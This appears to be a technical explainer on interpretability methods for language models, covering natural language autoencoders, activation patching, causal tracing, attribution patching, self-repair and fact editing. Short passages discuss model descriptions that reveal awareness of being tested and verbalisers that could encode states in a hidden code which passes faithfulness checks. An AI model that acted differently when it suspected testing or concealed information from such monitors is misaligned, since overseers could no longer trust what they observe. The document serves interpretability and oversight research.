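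Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the explanations from four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They found that between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in them were either unsupported or contradicted by the preceding text, though some of the unsupported claims might still describe something the model had inferred. Anthropic had reported that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, but when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved.

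The reward depends only on the rebuilt state, so a verbaliser may be rewarded for an invented name that merely indicates to the reconstructor that a name belongs there. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that a text can contain enough information to identify a state and still describe it wrongly. Suppose a verbaliser wrote "Rome" for every state that encodes Paris and "Paris" for every state that encodes Rome. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn the swap, and the reward would be just as high. The initial training on summaries makes such a crude code unlikely, but the reconstruction reward does not prevent it.

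Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the information seems to be in the meaning of the words rather than their exact form. The tests wouldn't detect the swap of Paris and Rome, because translation preserves it.

Directly rewarding true claims helps, but it can also make descriptions vague. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had a language model judge the claims and reward accurate ones. When they did this throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims, mostly by hedging. Adding the reward only for a short final phase made claims about the text substantially more accurate with little loss of detail.

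### Does the description come from the state?

Even a true description may not reveal anything about the target model's computation. The verbaliser could recover the prompt from the hidden states and answer it using facts stored in its own weights. Like a tuned lens, it could then output "Paris" before the target has retrieved that answer.

The simplest control is to give the verbaliser the text instead of the states. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues did this for six kinds of factual question, such as a country's currency. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.64 from the text alone, the same as a LatentQA verbaliser reading the states, while Patchscopes scored 0.38. The researchers then trained another model to reconstruct the prompt from the states. Answers from this reconstructed text were about as accurate as the LatentQA verbaliser's on most of the questions. Success on such questions therefore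 can't show that a verbaliser reads anything beyond the prompt.

A harder test uses facts that only the target was trained on. The same researchers fine-tuned a target on biographies of invented people, and neither method recovered any of their attributes. They also trained the verbaliser, but not the target, on such facts. A faithful verbaliser should then have been unable to recover the attributes, but the LatentQA verbaliser still gave the "right" one 27 per cent of the time on average. When both models had been trained on the facts, the figure was 24 per cent. A linear probe did no better in that case, so the states may have contained little information about the attributes.

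Some descriptions do help a model answer questions more accurately than the original text does. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. With almost all of 32 phrasings of the questions, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions than when it read the documents. However, the verbaliser had learned to produce informative descriptions, while the model reading the documents had no comparable training. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the documents, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either the descriptions or the documents.

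Another control shuffles the states, so that the verbaliser describes a state from a different prompt. If the answers stay equally good, they don't depend on the state. In a demanding version of this control, Lek and colleagues swapped the finished descriptions of very similar texts with different answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". After a few hundred training updates, a judge typically gave the correct answer 3 to 11 times as much probability with the matching description as with the swapped one, up from about 2 to 3 times at the start. So the descriptions contain information specific to their own states, despite all their false claims. A cruder check is to omit the states. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle without any states answered questions about politically censored facts more readily than one with them.

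Researchers can also change the state and check whether the description changes too. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions indicated awareness of being tested on 26 per cent of problems from a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations. A verbaliser might produce such descriptions just by recognising the benchmark from the problem's text. The descriptions became more common on all six evaluations when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a direction for being tested to the model's states, and less common when they subtracted it. The descriptions therefore respond to that direction, though steering can also change the text the model writes.

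The reconstructor, which turns a description back into a state, makes it possible to test whether editing the description changes what the model writes. Before Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, the NLA's description included "rabbit" as a possible rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit-related words to mouse-related ones, reconstructed a state from each version, and added the difference to the model's state. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. But adding a mouse direction might produce a mouse rhyme even if the original state had encoded no plan. Replacing the whole state with the reconstructed one is a stricter test. It had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked on Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

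A faithful description of a state's contents can still omit what caused the behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to predict whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the parameters "max" and "min" were renamed "a" and "b". Giving the agent activation oracles, NLAs or sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions over those it made from the transcript alone. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

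### Can a model predict its own patching results?

Verbalisers can also be trained directly on causal effects. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained explainer models to predict the results of activation patching. They gave a target model a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced its states at one token position, across a block of layers, with states from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer received the original prompt, the location and the patched-in vector, and had to predict whether the target's answer would change, and to what.

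The target was Qwen3-8B, which gave the following scores out of 100:

| Explainer | Entire prediction correct | Whether the answer changes (F1) | Content of the new output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 73.9 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 24.4 | 18.8 |

Qwen predicted its own results better than Llama predicted them, but only after training. The gap was larger when the models had to predict the effect of removing a hint from a multiple-choice question (83.4 against 58.1). Li, Guo and colleagues take this as evidence for privileged access, meaning that a model can learn to explain its own computations better than another model can.

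In a third task, explainers had to describe which texts activate a given feature of Llama-3.1-8B. The model scored 76.2 on its own features, but its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 and its chat version 77.1, both statistically indistinguishable from the model's own score. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9 with a randomly initialised map between the two models' states, and 74.1 when the researchers first trained that map to align them. Much of a model's advantage on its own features may therefore come from having similar coordinates, which closely related models share, rather than from special access to itself.

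Anyone can check these predictions by running the intervention, which is an advantage over free descriptions. But the explainer gets more than a third of the patching results wrong, and training it required tens of thousands of examples produced by other interpretability methods.

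## How does patching find the layer and position that matter?

Activation patching, which copies a state from one run of a model into another, can locate the states that matter if the two prompts differ in only one detail. For example, the clean prompt could be "The capital of France is", which the model completes with "Paris", and the corrupted prompt could be "The capital of Italy is", which it completes with "Rome". If copying a hidden state from the clean run into the corrupted run moves the answer towards "Paris", that state contains information that distinguishes France from Italy.

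### From two prompts to a grid

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the detail of interest and have the same number of tokens, so that their positions match.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its hidden states at every layer and position.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logits.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the hidden state at one layer and position with the saved clean one. Let the later layers compute as usual.
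5. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean answer.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every layer and position, and plot the results as a grid.

For step 5, researchers often use the logit difference between the two answers, rescaled so that 0 means no change from the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery of the clean result:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome" is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 2.6 after the patch. The recovery is (2.6 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 5.6/7 = 0.8. It is negative if the patched difference is below −3, and greater than 1 if it is above 4.

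An invented grid for these prompts might look like this:

| Clean state restored | At "France" | At "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| After layer 12 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| After layer 20 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| After the last layer | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The grid leaves out "The capital of" because these tokens come before the country, so their states are identical in both runs. The top and bottom rows would be the same for any model, since the runs initially differ only at the country and the prediction depends only on the final state at "is". Only the rows in between are informative. They show the relevant information reaching "is" between layers 12 and 20.

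Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives an example from GPT-2 Small, using a task called indirect object identification. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The corrupted prompt has "Mary gave" instead of "John gave", so the answer becomes "John". Restoring the clean state at the position of the second "John" recovered the original answer in early layers, while in later layers restoring it at the last token did. The change happened around layers 7 and 8, and the information didn't pass through any token in between.

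Such a grid shows where information goes, but not what the model does with it, so different computations can produce the same grid. For example, Nanda points out that attention could move the conclusion that "John" is a repeated name, or it could move the name itself and later layers could detect the repetition.

### Restoring clean states and inserting corrupted ones

Patching can also copy states from the corrupted run into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising, and call the restoration of clean states denoising. Denoising tests whether a clean state is sufficient to bring back the clean answer, while noising tests whether that state is necessary for it.

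The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose a component C produces the answer from the outputs of two earlier components, A and B:

| What C needs | Restore only A in the corrupted run | Corrupt only A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | Nothing changes, because B is still corrupted | The answer breaks |
| Either A or B | The answer comes back | Nothing changes, because B is still clean |

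A patch without an effect is therefore hard to interpret. If C needs both inputs, restoring only A has no effect, even though A carries half of what C needs. If either input is enough, as can happen in models with redundant components, corrupting only A has no effect, even though C can use A. In both cases, it would be wrong to conclude from the unchanged output that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, as *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, does.

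Restoring one component can also recover the model's answer without revealing the other components that produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output alone brings "Prize" back, because its output in the clean run already reflects both words. Restoring the head alone does not bring "Prize" back if the corrupted prompt also lacks "Peace". Corrupting the clean run one component at a time would reveal the neuron, the head and both embeddings.

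A state is also sufficient only given what the prompts have in common. The corrupted prompt about Italy is still a request for a capital, so a state that restores "Paris" need not contain that request.

Patching one component at a time can't show whether its effect depends on other components. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested this for two connected heads in GPT-2 Small's circuit for identifying indirect objects. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size. They treat this result as exploratory, and other pairs of components may interact much more.

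### Patching the stream or a single write

Restoring a whole hidden state shows that the information has arrived at that position, but not which block put it there. To find that out, researchers restore the output of a single block or attention head. With m for that output, the stream at the patched position becomes

new h = h(corrupted) + m(clean) − m(corrupted)

Suppose restoring the whole state at "is" recovers 0.1 of the logit difference when done just before layer 20 and 0.7 when done just after it. Layer 20 probably wrote the relevant information at "is". If restoring only that layer's attention output recovers 0.6 and restoring only its MLP output recovers nothing, attention moved the information there from another position. Patching the heads one by one may then show which of them moved it.

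A head identified by patching may only be passing on something that an earlier component computed. Path patching, which limits a patch to the connection between two chosen components, can help show whether the head computed the information or passed it on. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the whole residual stream, then moving to heads and MLP blocks, and using path patching last.

### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

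Activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that measures how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third variable, the mediator. In 2020, Vig and colleagues applied this method to gender bias in language models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used it to find where GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. They called their version causal tracing.

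One of their prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". To corrupt it, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens instead of writing a second prompt. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. They then restored one clean hidden state at a time and computed two effects on the probability P of the correct answer:

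total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

They averaged these over 1,000 factual statements that the model completed correctly, with ten samples of noise for each. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer from 27.0 to 8.47 per cent, and the paper reports an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Two sites in the grid stood out. The late site was at the last token of the prompt in the final layers, as expected. The early site was at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, and its average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15, almost half the total effect. The paper's appendix gives a different figure: restoring the state there raised the probability to 15.0 per cent, which would be a gain of 6.5 points, or about a third of the total effect.

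Meng and colleagues then restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP blocks and 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring ten layers centred on layer 32 raised the probability to 16.5 per cent.

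Another experiment tested whether the early site depends on MLP blocks. The researchers restored a hidden state at the last subject token while holding all MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding attention outputs fixed did not produce a similar pattern. The clean states in low layers therefore seem to need MLP processing before they can have an effect, and most of that processing seems to be complete by the higher layers.

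Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. In the running example, the MLP blocks would write "Paris" at "France". The experiments suggest that MLP processing at the subject matters, but they don't show that its output is already the requested fact. The MLP blocks might only identify which landmark "Space Needle" refers to, with later layers retrieving the city.

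The early site also appeared in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), although attention in their first layers seemed to play a larger part. Not every fact fitted the pattern. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the important states were at "Mitsubishi" instead of "Electric", and for some prompts no state in the subject had a strong effect. An average over 1,000 facts can therefore make the location look more uniform than it is across individual facts.

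### How the setup changes the result

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL to see how much its conclusions depended on the method. It compared noise with token replacement, which swaps the subject for a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". The peak effect of the MLP blocks at the last subject token was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. With windows of five layers, the clear peak around layer 16 almost disappeared under replacement.

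They suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways unrelated to the missing fact. In GPT-2 Small, certain heads copy the correct name to the output in the task with John and Mary. On clean prompts, these heads' attention to the correct name averaged 0.58. After noise, it fell to 0.26, with 0.21 on the other name. Restoring the earlier heads that direct this attention fully recovered the logit difference after token replacement (1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

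Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens instead of adding noise where possible, because noise can exaggerate effects. It doesn't always do so, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peak. The two methods also remove different information. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum preserves the fact that the subject is a famous landmark, which noise may remove.

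The choice of replacement decides what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give three ways to alter "The Colosseum is in":

- "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark, so patching traces how the model identifies it and recalls its location.
- The Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language, so patching traces where the model represents that.
- Changing "is in the city of" to "is in the country of" traces how the model selects which fact to recall.

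In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) show how much the locations found by patching can differ. They trained a three-layer transformer to reason in six hidden vectors instead of written steps. Given three numbers, the model had to multiply the first two and add 1, then multiply the result by the third and add 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50 each time.

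When they corrupted the third number, restoring the states at the six reasoning positions recovered none of the lost accuracy, while restoring the state at the answer position after the second layer recovered all of it. The results were nearly reversed when they corrupted the second number. Restoring the state just before the reasoning steps, after the second layer, recovered 100 per cent, and restoring the first reasoning step recovered about 80 per cent. Either experiment alone would have shown only one of the two routes to the answer. Restoring later reasoning steps had no effect in either experiment, although the logit lens could read the intermediate result at all six.

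The measured recovery also depends on the metric. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, the invented patch that moved the logit difference from −3 to 2.6 would raise the probability of "Paris" from 0.05 to 0.93, compared with 0.98 in the clean run. The recovery would be about 0.95 measured by probability, but 0.8 measured by logit difference. The two differ because the same change in logit difference shifts the probability most when the answers are about equally likely, and only slightly when one is already near certain.

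This affected the evidence for the early site in GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect of MLP blocks at the last subject token by their total effect at the subject's middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Causal tracing originally measured importance by probability. When it was measured by logit difference instead, the last subject token was barely more important than the middle ones, or even less so. The last token's special role is therefore less certain than it appeared from the original averages.

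Probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. In GPT-2 Small, token replacement reduced the correct name's probability to 0.03 on average. A harmful head could lower it by at most another 0.03, which is too little to stand out, so Zhang and Nanda missed one of the two known harmful heads when they measured probability. The logit difference has no such floor, but a patch that damages the model may lower the logit of "Rome" and so seem to restore "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest checking each answer's logit separately.

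Patching several layers together can exaggerate a peak. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a window of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL with the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured the effect by probability, as in causal tracing, the peak for windows of three, five and ten layers was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum. The layers may do something together that none can do alone, or restoring them all may stop corrupted information from spreading between them. The 6.6-point effect that causal tracing found for MLP blocks came from restoring ten layers together, so it doesn't show that the layer at the centre of the window is especially important.

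### Estimating many patches at once

Each square of a patching grid requires a separate run of the model. This is practical for whole hidden states on short prompts, but not for every neuron. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a 1,024-token prompt.

Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, estimates all these effects from gradients. Let M be the logit difference in the corrupted run as a function of one activation a, and let δ be the change that the patch would make:

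δ = a(clean) − a(corrupted)

For a small change, M is roughly linear, so

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M · δ

where ∇M is the gradient of M with respect to a in the corrupted run. Suppose the activation is a single number that the patch would raise from 0 to 2, and the gradient is 1.5. The estimated effect is 1.5 × 2 = 3, which would move the logit difference from −3 to 0.

One backward pass computes this gradient for every activation in the model, so attribution patching needs only two forward passes, to get the clean and corrupted activations, and one backward pass. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each one at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Since a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times as fast. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit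 Discovery*, apply attribution patching to the connections between components.

The estimate works best for small changes. Nanda found it decent for the outputs of individual heads but bad for whole hidden states. It can also fail for a small component if the model responds very nonlinearly. Attention is a common example, because the softmax is nearly flat when a head puts almost all its weight on one token. If only that token's key changes, its weight is σ(s), where s is its score relative to the others. At s = 8, the weight is 0.9997 and the slope is 0.0003. If a patch lowers s to −2, the gradient predicts a drop of about 0.003, but the weight falls by 0.88.

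Kramár and colleagues fix this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps that follow. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

They also found large errors when a neuron's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the logit difference directly and subtracts 4 through later layers, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimate is 5 − 5 = 0 and the neuron seems irrelevant. To prevent this, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which requires one backward pass per layer.

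Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the error directly. Its leading term is

½ · δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. In the numerical example, if the second derivative is −0.5, this term is ½ × (−0.5) × 2² = −1, and the corrected estimate is 2 instead of 3. The size of the correction divided by the size of the first estimate gives a reliability score, here 1/3. Zhang and Wang distrust estimates with scores above about 0.3.

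One head in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small helps detect repeated names. Patching it had the seventh-largest effect, but the first-order estimate ranked it 27th. Its score of 1.32 indicated that the estimate was inaccurate, and the correction raised it to 12th.

The correction can also be inaccurate when δ is large, so they also split the change into five smaller steps and corrected each one. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

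| Model and task | Attribution patching | With one correction | With five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

Five steps nearly removed the error for indirect objects in two of the three models. For factual recall, even the corrected estimates were off by about half the range, so they are too inaccurate to replace patching on that task.

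Kramár and colleagues therefore use the estimates to decide what to patch first. Patching the highest-ranked components shows which ones had their effects overestimated, but it can't find important components that were ranked low. To check for these, they patch random subsets of the remaining components and, for each component, compare the results from subsets that include it with those from subsets that don't. This gives a statistical upper limit on how large a missed effect could be, without a separate run for every component.

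## Why can patching point to the wrong place?

Most patching grids change one state or component at a time. This works well if each component affects the output independently. If one component's effect depends on another's, the grid can miss parts of the model that help produce the answer, even when every number in it is accurate.

### Two small networks

The earlier cases, in which a component needs either one or both of its inputs, correspond to two small networks. Let a and b be the outputs of two attention heads, both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. A later neuron combines them into c, and the model gives the clean answer when c is 1. In one network either head is enough, and in the other the neuron needs both:

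either: c = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

both: c = ReLU(a + b − 1)

If we corrupt only a, the first network still gives the correct answer, because c = 1 − ReLU(1 − 0 − 1) = 1. The second network no longer does, because c = ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0. The table also includes a network that averages the two heads.

| Intervention | Either is enough | Both are needed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run, corrupt a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
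| Clean run, corrupt a and b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, restore a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Corrupted run, restore a and b | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neither direction finds the heads in both of the first two networks. The two directions agree only when the heads' effects add up.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, point out that most automated searches for circuits only corrupt clean runs, so they tend to miss redundant components. Suppose a search tests components in turn and discards those without an effect. In the first network, corrupting a changes nothing, so the search discards it. Corrupting b then destroys the answer, so the search keeps b. If it had started with b, it would have kept a instead. Attribution patching from the clean run misses both, because the ReLU's input there is −1, where its slope is zero. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery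 for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports a test on a one-layer transformer built to implement the first network, in which none of the three search methods found both heads.

Chen and colleagues propose searching in both directions and comparing the results. They label a connection as jointly needed if only corruption finds it, redundant if only restoration finds it, and additive if both do. In GPT-2 Small, on the task with John and Mary, removing one redundant connection into a component had little effect, while removing one jointly needed connection did about as much damage as removing two. This test is partly a consistency check, since similar interventions had produced the labels. The labels also depend on how many connections each search keeps, so the researchers kept the same number from each.

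Almost all the redundant connections into a component came from components with the same function, while jointly needed connections typically came from components with different functions. But the circuits found by searching in both directions reproduced the model's output no better than those found by corruption alone, as expected, because one of two redundant paths is enough to give the answer. A circuit can therefore reproduce the model's behaviour while omitting half of what produces it.

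### Later components that compensate

Language models often behave like an imperfect version of the first network. When researchers ablate a component, later components change their output in ways that partly make up for the loss, an effect called self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how ablating an attention layer affects later layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 32 layers. For 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one attention layer's output with its outputs from 15 other prompts. They compared each later layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top token before and after the replacement. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made attention in layer 20 contribute more.

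Late MLP blocks normally lowered the top token's logit. After the ablation they lowered it less, which also limited the loss.

In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where the size of the lost contribution explained 92 per cent of its variance. By that depth, almost all of the compensation came from the MLP blocks. The model compensated even though it had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Self-repair must therefore have at least one cause other than dropout, which earlier work had suggested as an explanation.

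Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurements to single heads, ordinary text and several families of models. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating a helpful head made the correct token more probable.

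Some of the repair happens without any later attention head or MLP block. Ablating a head often shortens the final state, because the head's output tends to point in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, and the final normalisation then scales up what remains. With s for the state's length before the ablation and s′ for its length after it, the change is

change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) · logit + (s/s′) · change in direct effect

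Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and s/s′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the head's lost contribution, because it amplifies everything else that supports the token.

Rushing and Nanda studied one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it had the largest direct effects. Replacing its output with zeros always shortened the final state. Replacing it with an average did so on 98.75 per cent of these tokens, and replacing it with an output from other text did so on 90.66 per cent. They estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but call this only a rough indication. They also give 30 per cent as normalisation's share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

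Much of the remaining repair can come from a few neurons. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last MLP block, often made up for a tenth of one head's direct effect. In Pythia-160M, the neurons that compensated most changed from prompt to prompt, so a researcher can't find the backup neurons once and switch them off for every prompt.

Partial self-repair usually leaves the most important components visible, because a few components matter far more than the rest, but it can change their ranking. If a head contributes 1.0 and later components restore 70 per cent of that when it is ablated, its ablation score is 0.3. A head that contributes 0.5 without repair scores 0.5 and looks more important.

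### States the model never produces

The effect of normalisation suggests that at least part of self-repair is a side effect of the intervention, although Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was intentional. An ablated model can have a combination of activations that no prompt would produce. Its training didn't prepare it for such states, so its behaviour in them may reveal little about how it works on real text.

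Copying a real state from another prompt reduces the problem, but the copied state can still combine unnaturally with the rest of the run. For example, in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. The model reads each digit as a separate token. In one trial, the corrupted prompt contained 55 and 33, and the clean prompt contained 55 and 70. They copied the clean state after layer 13 at the last digit of the second number into the corrupted run.

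In this experiment, patches usually changed which position the model treated as holding the larger number, and it then answered with the number at that position in its own prompt. The expected answer was therefore 33, but the model answered 30. It seems to have taken the first digit from the corrupted prompt and the second from the patched state.

Across 400 trials in which the second number differed, this patch produced the expected first digit 98 per cent of the time, but the expected whole number only 11.5 per cent of the time. A heatmap based on the next token would have shown an almost perfect result. When the researchers patched only one direction of the same state, they got the expected first digit 79 per cent of the time and the expected whole number 78.5 per cent of the time.

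Rushing and Nanda suggest staying closer to normal states by not replacing activations with zeros, by holding the normalisation scale fixed, or by patching only the path between two components. Even then, patching may put the model in a state it could not reach on its own.

### Patching two things together

Whether two components are redundant or jointly needed only becomes clear when researchers intervene on both. Peng and colleagues did this in *Ablate and Rescue* when they zeroed two of a model's four parallel residual streams and restored one. They computed

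recovery = 1 − KL(one restored) / KL(both removed)

where KL is the divergence from the intact model's predictions. For streams 0 and 2, restoring the first recovered 81 per cent on average and restoring the second recovered 75 per cent. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that the two are redundant. They found no pair in which neither stream was sufficient alone but the two were sufficient together.

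These percentages are weaker evidence of redundancy than they appear. For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. If two streams shifted the logits equally and in the same direction, restoring one would halve the shift and remove about three quarters of the KL, even though neither stream could replace the other. This calculation is only a guide, because removing a whole stream isn't a small change, but it gives a recovery close to those observed. Setting streams to zero may also produce states the model never encounters.

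Hindupur and colleagues report a case where a model needs more than one component at once. In Qwen, head 14 of layer 14 copies information about the first number to the position of the second, where the model compares the two numbers. They write that patching a single head into a corrupted run has almost no effect, so when searching for important heads they also restored the state from layer 13 at the same position.

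The results for two numbers show a less extreme pattern. When the first number differed between the prompts, patching one direction in the head's output gave the expected answer in 46 per cent of trials, patching a direction in the layer-13 state gave it in none, and patching both gave it in 67.5 per cent. A heatmap of single patches would have given the layer-13 direction a score of zero, although patching it made the first patch more effective.

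Patching the head's direction in the whole residual stream just after attention, instead of only in the head's output, succeeded in 71 per cent of trials by itself. Other components may therefore supply some of the information that the single-head patch lacked, along the same direction.

### Where to edit a fact

Researchers often want to locate a computation so they can change it. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to motivate ROME, a method that edits one MLP block so that the model gives a new answer about a subject. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether tracing a particular fact shows which layer is best for editing it.

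They used 652 facts that GPT-J, which has 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned when they restored MLP outputs in a window of five layers, and took the largest effect across tokens. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, one at a time, and scored the edit as

edit success = (P(after) − P(before)) / (1 − P(before))

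where P is the probability of the new answer. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.91, for example, gives 0.81/0.9 = 0.9.

Facts were not reliably easier to change at the layers where tracing located them. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was near zero at most layers, and −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

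There was little variation for tracing to explain, since ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last. The last layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7 per cent. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, and in these wider tests the layer alone explained only 58.5 per cent of the variance on average. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the four tasks were:

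- Produce the answer that the model gives when noise corrupts the university's name.
- Make "Spain" less probable.
- Make "Spain" more probable.
- Make "Spain" more probable while noise corrupts the name, which is closest to what causal tracing does.

Across all methods and tasks, tracing explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variance. The relationship was clearest for fine-tuning in the last task, where tracing explained about 3 per cent. Even there, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results. The main finding also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset and for another way of locating facts.

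Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows which states carry a fact during a run, while editing requires knowing where a change to the weights would alter the answer, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. The two places can differ because all layers write to the same stream. If MLP blocks around layer 15 supply "Paris", a strong enough edit at layer 6 might still make the model answer "Rome". Tracing also helped choose which token to edit, since ROME works better on average at the last subject token than at other tokens.

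A successful edit is therefore also weak evidence of where something is encoded. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examined a claim that 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B encode truthfulness. Adding a simple direction at these heads, which had been selected using probes, made answers more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

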